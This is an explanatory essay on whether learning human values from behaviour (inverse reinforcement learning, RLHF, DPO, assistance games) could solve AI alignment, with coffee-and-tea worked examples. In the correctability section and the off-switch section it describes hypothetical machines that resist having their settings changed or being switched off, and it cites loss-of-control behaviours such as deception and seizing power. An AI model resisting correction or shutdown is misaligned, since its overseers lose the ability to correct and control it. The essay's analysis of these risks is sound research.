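# Learning Human Values from Behaviour, and Whether It Would Solve AI Alignment

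## What the proposal is and what solving alignment would require

Value alignment means getting an AI system to act in accordance with what people value. One long-standing proposal is to have the system learn those values from people instead of having a programmer specify them. Researchers have worked on versions of this idea since about 2000, when the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for inferring goals from behaviour. Many AI products now use methods descended from it. People who know the methods well disagree about whether the proposal could make very capable AI systems safe.

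Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, describes the proposal in three steps. The AI observes what the user says and does, infers the user's preferences, and then tries to make the world better according to those preferences, perhaps while working alongside the user and asking questions.

"Observe" here includes collecting people's judgments and corrections as well as watching what they do. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's outputs, and developers fit a scoring rule to the comparisons. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) describes robots that learn from the moments when a person takes over the controls. Both what the person does differently and when they step in are clues to what they value.

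The middle step can be done in two ways. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the goal that best explains the behaviour. A predictive model of people only forecasts what they will do, say or judge. Some researchers would base such models on predictive coding, a theory that the brain constantly reduces the gap between what it predicts and what it senses.

Whether inferred goals are good enough to act on depends largely on how large the action is. Christiano thinks they already work well enough for driving from one place to another, but probably would not work well enough for designing a city or running a company.

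### A cup of coffee

Suppose a household robot watches a woman, Ana, make coffee each morning. Researchers describe a scene like this with four terms. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, such as seven o'clock with the machine off and beans in the jar. An *action* is something Ana can do in that state, such as switching the machine on, and it leads to a new state. A *reward function* is a rule that gives each state or action a number, with higher numbers meaning better for the agent. A *policy* is a rule for what an agent does in each state, such as switching the machine on if it is off and pouring the coffee if it is ready.

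Suppose a coffee is worth 10 points to Ana, and each minute she spends getting it subtracts 1. Making coffee at home takes three minutes and scores 7, walking to the café takes eight minutes and scores 2, and going without scores 0, so Ana makes her coffee at home. When her machine breaks, the café becomes her best option and she walks there instead, although her reward function has not changed.

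The main attraction of inferring reward functions is that a robot can use them in situations it hasn't observed. If it has estimates of how much Ana values coffee and time, it can work out her trip to the café without having seen her make it, which it couldn't do with only a record of her mornings at the coffee machine.

The robot may do any of three things with what it has seen, and much confusion comes from running them together.

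The robot may copy what Ana does, pressing the same buttons at seven whether or not she is at home. This is imitation, and the robot has learned a policy. If Ana burns the coffee, a robot that copies her exactly will burn it too. Rohin Shah, who studied IRL as a doctoral student at Berkeley, points out in *What is ambitious value learning?* that much work on IRL also aims to imitate humans, and that imitation could at best match human performance.

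The robot may adopt Ana's wish for coffee as its own. It infers that coffee is worth 10 points, takes that reward function as its goal and tries to get coffee for itself. When one scoop of beans remains, it competes with Ana for it. Ordinary IRL only estimates Ana's reward function and leaves open how to use the estimate, but it leads to this result if an engineer simply installs the estimate as the robot's goal. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) object, "we don't want the robot to want coffee!" Here, the robot "wants" coffee only in the sense that its score rises when it has coffee.

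The robot may instead help Ana get her coffee. Its score is then Ana's score, so it puts the last scoop in her cup. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say this is an easy way to fix the flaw of a robot wanting coffee for itself. The robot has one permanent objective, which is to maximise the human's reward, and it gets better at this as it learns what that reward is. They formalised the idea as a game, now usually called an assistance game, in which a machine serves a person's reward function without knowing what that function is.

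The fix settles whose reward counts but leaves open how the robot would find out what Ana's reward function is, or whether she has one. Most of the dispute is about these questions.

### Why people turned to learning values

The older way to give a machine a purpose is to write it down, but written purposes leave things out. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food and family turned to gold too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a standard textbook's example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for each bit of dirt it picks up. Its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, forever. *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016) describes a robot cook that finds no meat in the house and serves the cat, because nobody told it that the cat was more valuable as a pet than as food. A programmer can patch each case after it comes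 up, but a list of everything people care about has no obvious end, and a powerful system may find a gap before the programmer does. Russell's answer, as he explained it to Conn, is to treat what people ask for as evidence about what they want, rather than as a definitive statement of it. Shah adds that machine learning is good at using data to pick one hypothesis out of a vast number, so perhaps it could find the specification that nobody manages to write.

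### What a full solution has to do

When Carroll (2018) surveyed the field in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, there was no agreed definition of alignment for the proposal to meet. One popular definition, from Christiano, emphasises the system's motives: a system is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what the person wants. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) instead divides the problem into learning a reward function from the user's feedback and training a policy to pursue it.

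A full solution to alignment based on learned values must define what the system should aim for (specification), work out that goal from existing data (inference), make the system pursue it as the system grows more capable (motivation), and keep the system correctable if any of this fails. A method can succeed at one of these and fail at another.

Shah describes the specification problem as that of *defining* the behaviour people would want from an AI. For example, Ana reaches for a coffee at four in the afternoon, although in January she resolved to cut down. If she knew what the afternoon cup does to her sleep, she might give up that one and keep the rest. What she does, what she resolved to do and what she would do if better informed are all facts about her, so observing her more closely would not settle which of them is what she values. Shah allows hopelessly impractical means of solving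 the problem, such as unlimited computing power and records of what a person would do in any simulated life, complete with false memories. He calls the hope of learning an explicit function from data like that "ambitious value learning". The function would capture what people care about, so that an AI maximising it could do better for people than they could do for themselves.

The problem of inference arises once we drop those allowances. Real data are finite and come only from situations that have actually arisen, so a robot that has seen Ana eat three breakfasts can infer little about her values, even with a perfect definition of them. Shah lists some of what can go wrong. The system may act on its estimate before the estimate has settled. The estimate may not hold in circumstances unlike those it came from. Or the learning procedure may get stuck at a mediocre answer because every small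 change makes it worse.

Knowing what someone values is different from being motivated to serve it. A café's pricing software could predict to the minute when Ana will want a coffee, and its owner could use the prediction to charge her more. An AI system might likewise model human values very well and use the model for some other end. Alignment also has to hold as the system becomes more capable. A weak system has few options, so behaviour that looks helpful is little evidence of how a strong one would act.

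Solving alignment also requires that people be able to correct the system. Suppose Ana's doctor tells her to stop drinking coffee, and she tries to change the robot's settings. If the robot simply maximises its current function, it has a reason to stop her, because the new settings would lead to less coffee and a lower score on that function. Shah raised this difficulty in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (Perry, 2018), when Perry suggested that an AI could keep updating its picture of human values as people change. Those updates help only if the system allows them. Correctability is especially important because people who can correct a system can tolerate some error in meeting the other requirements.

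In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets a less demanding standard than these four requirements. He counts the problem as solved once people have built superintelligent AI agents and can safely get their main benefits without rogue AIs taking control. He does not require perfect motives, safety that lasts for ever, or safety that extends to the most powerful systems anyone could build. A machine with a slightly wrong picture of Ana's values could pass, provided it does not resist correction, deceive people or seize power. Carlsmith lists resisting correction or shutdown first among the behaviours that add up to a loss of control. So a method of learning values could fall short of a full solution and still be useful, even if someone proves that it cannot be perfect.

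### What "restating the problem" means

A common complaint is that learning values from behaviour only restates the alignment problem, meaning that it moves the difficulty into an assumption the method needs but cannot supply.

Shah gave Perry the example of a graduate student who puts off a paper, works frantically in the last days and misses the deadline. A program that assumes people are good at getting what they want would have to infer something odd, perhaps that graduate students like to miss deadlines. If the program is given a description of human failings that includes procrastination, it can infer that the student wanted to submit and could have used some help. The student's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the description, which a programmer wrote. If a correct description of human failings is as hard to write as a correct list of human values,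 the programmer's task is no easier than before.

Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, makes a similar charge in philosophical terms. Hume observed that facts alone never entail what ought to be. An assistance game seems to avoid this problem by assuming that the human has a utility function (here, a reward function) and using the data only to estimate it. Spizzirri argues that this assumption is itself a claim about what matters, so it "relocates the is-ought gap rather than crossing it".

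The charge that a proposal merely restates the problem is easy to overuse, because all inference rests on assumptions. A mercury thermometer works only if mercury expands in a regular way, but physicists can check that by other means, so the thermometer does more than restate the problem of measuring temperature. The charge is fair only if the missing assumption is about as hard to obtain as the result it was supposed to deliver, and there is no independent way to check it. Christiano suspects that this is true of human error, because he doubts that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of their goals is any easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour. If the assumption turned out to be much easier to obtain than a solution to the original problem, though, reducing the problem to that assumption would be progress.

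### The main views

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reported in Quanta Magazine in December 2022 that many people in the alignment community thought inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) was the most promising path forward. Russell would build machines that stay unsure what people want and keep learning it from what people do. Christiano thinks the approach optimistically assumes that we can separate a person's real values from their mistakes in pursuing them. Shah, who discussed with Filan (2020) his attempt to learn people's biases and goals together, expects inferred values to be of some use as a guide to what an AI should do now, but rejects the plan of inferring a utility function once and optimising it forever.

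Others doubt that there are fixed values to infer. Spizzirri argues that no fixed formal object, whether a reward function or a set of written principles, is enough for robust alignment. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that IRL, preference learning and RLHF all assume a single objective whose authority never changes. The essay *Goodhart* calls for value learning that doesn't need "True Values".

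One concern is that optimising a nearly correct version of human values hard enough leads to catastrophe. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which it would. Some researchers expect capable systems to learn what people value in the course of learning to predict people, which would leave the problem of getting those systems to act on those values.

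## Inferring a reward function from what people do

In reinforcement learning, a machine starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour. According to lecture slides from McGill University (2024), Kalman posed a version of the problem for control engineers in 1964. Russell defined the machine-learning version in 1998. His definition, quoted in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007), takes as given what an agent does and senses, plus a model of its environment.

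### The case for inferring rewards

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the field of reinforcement learning rests on the assumption that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". In their example, a highway driver trades off speed, distance from other cars, a mild preference for one lane and many other things. Abbeel and Ng could drive, but they didn't believe they could write down how much weight to give each one. Copying a driver's exact path wouldn't work either, because the traffic is different every time.

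A reward function can be much shorter than a policy. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) models Pittsburgh's roads as more than 300,000 segments. A policy has to specify a move from every segment, and each destination needs its own policy. The paper's reward function describes roads and turns with 22 features and uses the same weights for every destination. A shorter reward function also takes less data to learn. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto (2016), the number of demonstrations required grows with the number of features in the reward function and does not depend on the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy.

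A machine with the right reward function could also do better than its teacher, a benefit that Toussaint (2024) lists in his lecture *Inverse RL*. If Ana takes a roundabout route to the café, a robot that knows what she values and has a map can find the short one. But it must first conclude that she took the long way by mistake rather than because she enjoys the walk.

Errors also compound in plain imitation. The simplest kind, behaviour cloning, trains a model to predict the teacher's action in each situation the teacher met. One error takes the learner somewhere the teacher never went, where it is likely to make more. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) cites a theorem by Ross and colleagues that if the clone errs at a rate ε in the teacher's situations, the bound on its expected mistakes over T steps grows with T²ε. For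 ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that term is 10 mistakes. It falls to Tε, or 0.1 mistakes, if the learner can act during training and the teacher supplies the right action wherever the learner ends up. That remedy needs no reward function, so some of what people credit to IRL comes from letting the learner practise.

Practice doesn't help when the teacher knows something the learner can't see. A driver who already knows which bridge is closed doesn't slow down to read the sign, so a machine that copies her won't read it either. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) infers rewards in such cases from both the demonstrations and a prior assumption about how much to penalise exploratory behaviour that the expert had no need to show.

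### Starting from optimal behaviour

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) introduced the first algorithms for extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". Suppose the world has finitely many states and we know the person's whole policy. We call whatever she does in each state "action 1". R is the list of rewards, one per state, and P₁ is the table of probabilities that action 1 leads from each state to each other state. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

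The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Under the person's policy, the list of values V therefore satisfies V = R + γP₁V, which gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Her policy is optimal exactly when no single departure from it leads to a better next state on average. For every other action a, then:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the condition from the standard equation for optimal behaviour. R is the only unknown in the condition and appears only linearly, so a computer can search the permitted reward functions efficiently.

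Many reward functions make the observed behaviour optimal. One that is zero everywhere always does, since it makes every policy optimal. To choose among them, Ng and Russell added two criteria, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains. One favours rewards that make the observed action beat the next best action by a wide margin, with a cap on the size of the rewards. The other favours small rewards and tends to leave most states at zero. Both are sensible, but neither comes from the data. If Ana made her coffee at home when the café was an option, her behaviour shows only that home was at least as good, but the first criterion would widen the gap between the two as far as the other constraints allow. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined.

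Assuming that the teacher acts optimally also removes one of the attractions of IRL, which is that a machine might outperform its teacher. If the algorithm accepts only rewards for which the teacher's policy is already the best possible, no machine can beat the teacher on those rewards in the same setting. It could still do well in a new setting, where the teacher's old policy no longer applies. The assumption has been common since then. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the usual approach as assuming that the observed agent follows an optimal policy, even when the agent is a driver braking to let another car merge.

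### Matching the teacher without finding the reward

Abbeel and Ng aimed to match the expert's performance without having to recover the expert's reward function. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as "in the right lane" or "has just hit another car", and that the expert is trying to maximise it, perhaps without succeeding. A policy's feature expectations are the totals of each feature it produces over time, with later moments discounted. Its score is the sum of these totals multiplied by their weights, so two policies with the same totals get the same score whatever the weights are. The learner can therefore match the expert's score by matching the expert's totals, even if it doesn't know the weights. If its totals are within a distance ε of the expert's, its score is also within ε, provided that the absolute values of the true weights add up to no more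 than 1.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick a policy at random and compute its feature totals.
2. Find the weights on which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is smaller than ε.
4. Otherwise, use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

The designer can then inspect the collection and choose a policy, or let the machine pick one at random with suitable probabilities. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds the loop needs to finish grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

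Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on a simulated highway. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The car always went faster than the traffic and sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash. The "nice" style put avoiding collisions first, and the "nasty" style was to hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm's driving looked like the demonstration in all five styles. It gave collisions a weight of −0.077 for the nice style and +0.234 for the nasty one. These signs make sense, but Abbeel and Ng say explicitly that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights and that the algorithm may not recover the true reward.

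The guarantee covers performance in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations, so it doesn't establish that rewards carry over to new settings. For that, the weights must be correct, at least for whatever changes. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* warns that a learned reward tested in one environment may encourage very different behaviour in a slightly different one.

### Maximum entropy and the taxi drivers

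Real people are inconsistent, and then many different mixtures of routes produce the same feature totals. Ziebart and colleagues settled the choice with the principle of maximum entropy. Among all the probability distributions over routes that match the observed totals, they took the one that spreads probability most evenly, so that it contains no preference beyond what the totals require. When actions have predictable results, that distribution has a simple form:

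P(route) = exp(θ · f(route)) / Z(θ)

Here f(route) is the list of the route's feature counts, θ is the list of weights, and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all routes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Routes with equal reward are equally likely, and a route becomes exponentially more likely as its reward rises. The driver therefore no longer has to be perfect, because the model allows her to take worse routes, only less often.

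To fit the weights, the algorithm maximises the log-probability of the routes that people actually took. The slope of that quantity, which shows how to adjust each weight, is a subtraction:

gradient = observed feature counts − expected feature counts

Suppose drivers cover an average of six motorway miles per trip and the current weights predict four. The gradient for motorway miles is then 2, so the algorithm raises that weight. It keeps adjusting every feature's weight in this way until the predictions match the observations. When actions have predictable results, the algorithm can't get stuck on weights that are only locally best. Listing every route would take far too long, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination to get the probability of each turn, then forwards from the start to calculate the expected number of visits to each road.

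Ziebart and colleagues' work on predicting taxi drivers' routes is one of the early successes of IRL. They collected GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They divided these into about 13,000 trips and dropped roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of what remained and tested on the other 7,403 trips. Each model had to predict the route from the start and destination.

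| Model | Average share of distance predicted | Trips at least 90% right |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Turn-by-turn choice model, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Turn-by-turn choice model, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 78.79% | 52.98% |

Learning what drivers care about, instead of assuming that they want the fastest route, made the predicted route close to correct for nearly ten more trips in every hundred. The turn-by-turn model achieved most of the same gain, so the improvement came more from inferring a reward than from the maximum-entropy refinement. The refinement does fix a flaw in the turn-by-turn model. If three equally good routes lead from A to B and two of them share their first turn, the turn-by-turn model gives the third route a probability of 50%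 and the others 25% each. Drivers then appear to prefer the third route only because of how the roads are laid out. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third.

The test measured predictive accuracy. If cab drivers avoid a certain kind of turn out of habit, the fitted weights will penalize that turn just as they would if the drivers had a good reason to avoid it.

### Tea, coffee and degrees of belief

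The exponential rule also applies to single choices, where it is usually called Boltzmann rationality. Under this rule, people choose each option with probability proportional to exp(β × value), so they choose better options more often. A β of zero means choosing at random, and a very large β means almost never making a mistake.

Suppose Ben, who lives with Ana, picks tea over coffee 73% of the time. Under this rule the odds of tea against coffee are exp(β × gap), where the gap is how much more reward he gets from tea. Rearranging gives:

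gap = ln(0.73 / 0.27) / β

The logarithm comes to 0.99. With β = 1, Ben prefers tea by about 1 point, and with β = 2, by about half a point. His choices determine only the product of β and the gap, so the value of β has to come from another source.

Ramachandran and Amir used the same rule to infer a whole distribution over reward functions instead of a single answer. They start with a prior, meaning a probability for each candidate reward function before seeing any behaviour, and update it after each choice:

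P(R | choices) ∝ P(R) × P(choice 1 | R) × P(choice 2 | R) × …

Suppose we consider only two hypotheses about Ben, "prefers tea by 1" and "prefers coffee by 1", starting at even odds and with β = 1. He chooses tea with probability 0.73 under the first and 0.27 under the second, so each cup of tea multiplies the odds in favour of the first by e, about 2.72. The probability of the tea hypothesis is 73% after one cup of tea, 88% after two, and about 95% after three. A cup of coffee on the fourth day would bring it back to 88%.

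The 95% depends on which hypotheses were included. Suppose we add a third, that the person doesn't care, and start with all three equally likely. After three cups of tea, the probability of "prefers tea by 1" is only 73%, and the probability of indifference is 23%, because someone who doesn't care will pick tea three times in a row one time in eight.

For longer tasks, Ramachandran and Amir replace the immediate reward of an action with the total expected reward of taking it and then acting as well as possible. When Ana walks to the café, the total includes both the tiresome walk and the coffee at the end. They also showed that if the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's older algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a prior that puts most rewards near zero, so its preference for small rewards amounts to that prior.

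Their experiments used randomly generated worlds of 10 to 1,000 states and two imperfect agents. One had stopped learning a little short of the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and the policies it produced lost less reward. Both agents were fairly competent, though, and human mistakes can be larger and more systematic. The method was also slow, because testing a candidate reward function requires working out how to act well under it. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) made each step take much less computation and extended this kind of sampling to worlds with continuous states.

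Ramachandran and Amir also proved that a machine that is uncertain about the reward function and must commit to one policy does best, on average, by optimising the mean of its candidate reward functions. With the two hypotheses about Ben at 95% and 5%, the mean is a preference for tea of about 0.9, so the machine would serve him tea every day. This scores higher on the inferred reward than Ben's own choices, because he still picks coffee about a quarter of the time. The formula treats those coffees as mistakes, but if Ben chose them because he likes a change, he would disagree that tea every day is better.

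### Learning from comparisons

People can often recognise good behaviour that they couldn't produce. In The Gradient's example, anyone can see whether a simulated runner is running properly, but almost nobody could specify the sequence of joint movements. RLHF relies on this. Toussaint describes the loop from Christiano and colleagues' 2017 work, which trains a policy on the current reward estimate, shows a person pairs of short clips of the policy's behaviour, asks which clip is better, updates the estimate and repeats.

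For language models, the clips become two answers, y₁ and y₂, to the same prompt x. Developers usually turn the comparisons into rewards with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

This is the tea and coffee rule with β set to 1. Developers adjust a neural network r, the reward model, until it gives high probability to the choices people made. This is still inferring a reward function from behaviour, although the behaviour is now a judgment about two texts, so Sun and van der Schaar class RLHF as a form of IRL.

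Developers then freeze the reward model and train the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before this training. The penalty limits how much training can exploit the reward model's errors.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, gets rid of the separate reward model. Write π₀(y | x) for the probability that the reference model gives to answer y, and λ for the strength of the penalty. The policy π that best balances reward against the penalty is:

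π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x)

Solving for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = λ ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + λ ln Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers. The rest can replace r in the Bradley-Terry formula. Developers then train the language model itself so that the formula predicts people's choices. The formula still contains a reward, which now measures how much more likely the model is to give an answer than it was before this training.

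Suppose the reference model gives each of two answers a probability of 10%, and training moves them to 20% and 5%. With λ = 1, the implied rewards are ln 2 and −ln 2, apart from the shared term. They differ by ln 4, or about 1.4, so the formula predicts that people will prefer the first answer 80% of the time.

Sun and van der Schaar report that DPO is simpler and more stable to train, while RLHF with a separate reward model can beat it after careful tuning. Both methods treat the preferences they measure as if they came from one person. If 73 out of 100 people always prefer one answer and 27 always prefer the other, a single reward function fitted to all of them has a gap of about 1 between the answers, the same as for Ben alone, so it can't distinguish disagreement between people from one person wavering. Sun and van der Schaar describe several attempts to fix this, including a method by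 Luo and colleagues that splits the reward into separate components. The first component follows the majority preference, and the others capture different qualities that people care about.

### What rewards add to imitation in language models

A language model fits the IRL framework easily. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the next state is the text with that token added, so only the reward is missing. Sun and van der Schaar point out that ordinary pre-training and fine-tuning on good example answers are both behaviour cloning, because the model learns to predict what the writers of the text wrote next.

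Researchers can also infer a reward from such examples. The same pair called this "alignment from demonstrations" in earlier work. They train a second model, a discriminator, to tell expert answers from the language model's own. If D is the probability it gives to an answer being the expert's, the reward is ln D − ln(1 − D), which rises as the discriminator rates the answer more likely to be the expert's. The language model trains on that reward while the discriminator keeps learning to distinguish its answers from the expert's.

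The two methods can produce different behaviour from the same examples. Fine-tuning penalises the model for giving low probability to anything an expert wrote, so the model tends to cover all of the experts' styles. The discriminator method penalises the model for writing things that experts wouldn't, so it tends to settle on a few safe styles. Neither method aims to improve on the experts' answers.

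Sun and van der Schaar give three reasons for wanting an explicit reward model as well. The first is that writing an ideal answer is slow and expensive, while large numbers of ordinary users can choose the better of two. Comparisons also let a model surpass all the people who wrote examples for it, because a judge only has to recognise the better answer. For value learning, this is probably the strongest of the three reasons.

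Another advantage of a reward model is that it can still be used after training. A developer can generate several answers, score them all and show the user only the best, which is called best-of-N sampling. This requires no further training of the language model, and in the studies that Sun and van der Schaar cite it is competitive with full reinforcement learning, although generating many long answers takes a lot of computation. Best-of-N sampling depends only on how the answers are ranked. Sun and van der Schaar report that a simple classifier which sorts answers into preferred and rejected can provide this ranking, and that it often performs better than the Bradley-Terry model when people's judgments are noisy.

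The remaining reason comes from training models on mathematics. Fine-tuning on worked solutions tends to improve accuracy on familiar kinds of question, but often fails to teach reasoning that carries over to new ones. Models trained by reinforcement learning, such as DeepSeek-R1, developed long chains of reasoning and learned to go back and correct themselves. This is good evidence that optimising a reward can achieve things that copying can't. It is much weaker evidence for inferring rewards from people, because DeepSeek-R1's training relied on checking whether answers were correct, which didn't require working out what anyone valued.

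Even in mathematics, a higher score doesn't show that the reward was right. Sun and van der Schaar cite studies by Shao and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues in which spurious or minimal rewards also improved performance significantly. Researchers often attribute those gains to the format of the answers, saying that training pushed the models towards well-structured solutions they could already produce.

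## Machines that assist people while unsure what they want

IRL produces an estimate of what a person wants, but leaves open what a machine should do while that estimate is still poor. Stuart Russell's approach to AI safety starts from this question. The three principles in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* come to this:

1. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences.
2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
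3. Its evidence about them is, ultimately, human behaviour.

Unlike an ordinary reinforcement learner, a machine built on Russell's principles is uncertain what people want, so it treats a command, a correction or an attempt to switch it off as evidence about their preferences. The ordinary learner takes its reward function as given, so nothing a person does can count as evidence that the function is wrong.

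Russell (2024), in the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, said he had spent about a decade looking for a mathematical problem whose solution people would be happy with however well a machine solved it. Optimising a fixed objective isn't such a problem, because a machine can achieve the objective it was given without producing what people want, as in the story of King Midas. He thinks imitating people is no better, because a model that learns to imitate them is likely to adopt their goals as its own, like a robot that learns from a coffee drinker and then wants coffee for itself. His example is a chatbot that tries to persuade a user to marry it. Russell proposes the assistance game instead, in which a machine tries to help people while unsure what they want. He expects machines that solve it to defer to people, to avoid changing things when unsure whether people want them changed, and to accept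 shutdown. He thinks that "under certain assumptions" we can prove that people would be happy with the result, and most of the dispute is about those assumptions.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by these parts:

- S, the possible states of the world;
- two sets of actions, one for the person and one for the machine;
- T, the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
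- Θ, the possible settings θ of the person's preferences;
- R(s, a, b; θ), the reward when the person does a and the machine does b in state s;
- P₀, the probabilities of each starting state and each θ, which both players know;
- γ, the discount factor.

The game starts with a randomly chosen state and θ, and only the person sees θ. At each step both players see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. Both receive the same reward R. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximises the expected total reward.

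Teaching and learning both follow from the shared score, although the definition requires neither. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with an example in which a person wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ, where θ can be any number from 0 to 1. She goes first and can make two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

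Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot can conclude only that θ is below 0.5, so it acts on the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, worth 1, and the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 points on the items she makes and gains 4.1 on the items the robot makes. In the best joint solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

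Most IRL methods assume that people behave as if no machine were watching, which rules out this kind of teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid, using 500 randomly chosen reward functions. In one of their examples, an expert demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, while a teaching demonstrator visited both good spots. The robot, which inferred rewards with maximum entropy IRL, did better on every measure after teaching demonstrations than after expert ones. It also did best when it assumed the person was moderately rational. If a robot assumes the person acts at random, it learns nothing from watching, and if it assumes the person acts perfectly, it can't distinguish between the many reward functions that predict the same route.

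*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a limit on what a robot can learn from a person who acts as if alone. Walking to the kitchen is the right first step for Ana whether she wants coffee or tea, so a robot that starts out thinking the two equally likely will still think so after seeing her do it, however rational she is. If tea had two equally good first steps and coffee only the one they share, seeing her take the shared step would raise the probability of coffee to just two thirds. The paper proposes that the person choose her action with the robot's inference in mind, and that the robot interpret the action as chosen that way. Under some conditions, one round of this reasoning gives an optimal solution to the whole game.

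The formal game assumes that the person knows θ from the start, although real people are often still finding out what they like. The game is also hard to solve. In general, games in which two cooperating players each have private observations are among the hardest planning problems in computer science. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that assistance games are easier because θ is the only private information, so the machine needs to track only the current state and its probabilities for θ.

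Their method still had to consider every plan the person might follow, where a plan gives an action for each possible θ. With three actions and 20 settings of θ, there are about 3.5 billion plans. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and no longer needed to assume that the person is rational. In the solutions to their larger problems, the person also taught the machine.

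A computed solution to an assistance game gives the person and the machine a policy each, but nobody can program the person to follow theirs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open how two independent players would settle on matching policies. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a version played over many rounds, in which the assistant sees only what the person does. It measures failure by how far the two fall short together.

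### The off switch

A machine with almost any fixed goal has a reason to stop people from turning it off, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) whether uncertainty about the goal removes that reason. In their game, a robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once without asking the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

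Suppose the robot assigns a 0.7 probability to the action being worth +10 to Ana and a 0.3 probability to it being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If Ana never makes mistakes, she allows the action when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad. Deferring to her then has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the robot does best by leaving the decision to her.

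The robot gains from deferring because Ana's decision depends on something she knows and the robot doesn't. It has no preference for being off. If lightning tripped the switch at random, the robot would never do better by waiting than by choosing the better of its other two options, acting or shutting itself down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than either, and is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability both to the action being good and to its being bad.

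Now suppose that Ana makes the wrong choice with probability e, whichever kind of action it is. Then:

value of deferring = 0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 20 = 7 − 13e

This is greater than 1 only when e is below 6/13, or about 0.46. A robot that is certain the action is worth +10 gets 10 by acting and 10 × (1 − e) by deferring, so deferring gains it nothing even if Ana never makes mistakes, and leaves it worse off if she sometimes does.

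For a robot whose beliefs follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula:

gain from deferring = σ² × (how strongly the person's choice responds to the action's value) − |μ| × (probability that she overrules the robot's best guess)

The first term is what the person's judgment adds, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The last is the loss overruling would cause if it were random, like the lightning. Their example of when deferring is a bad idea is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is nearly certain what it should do and the toddler's choices reveal very little, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

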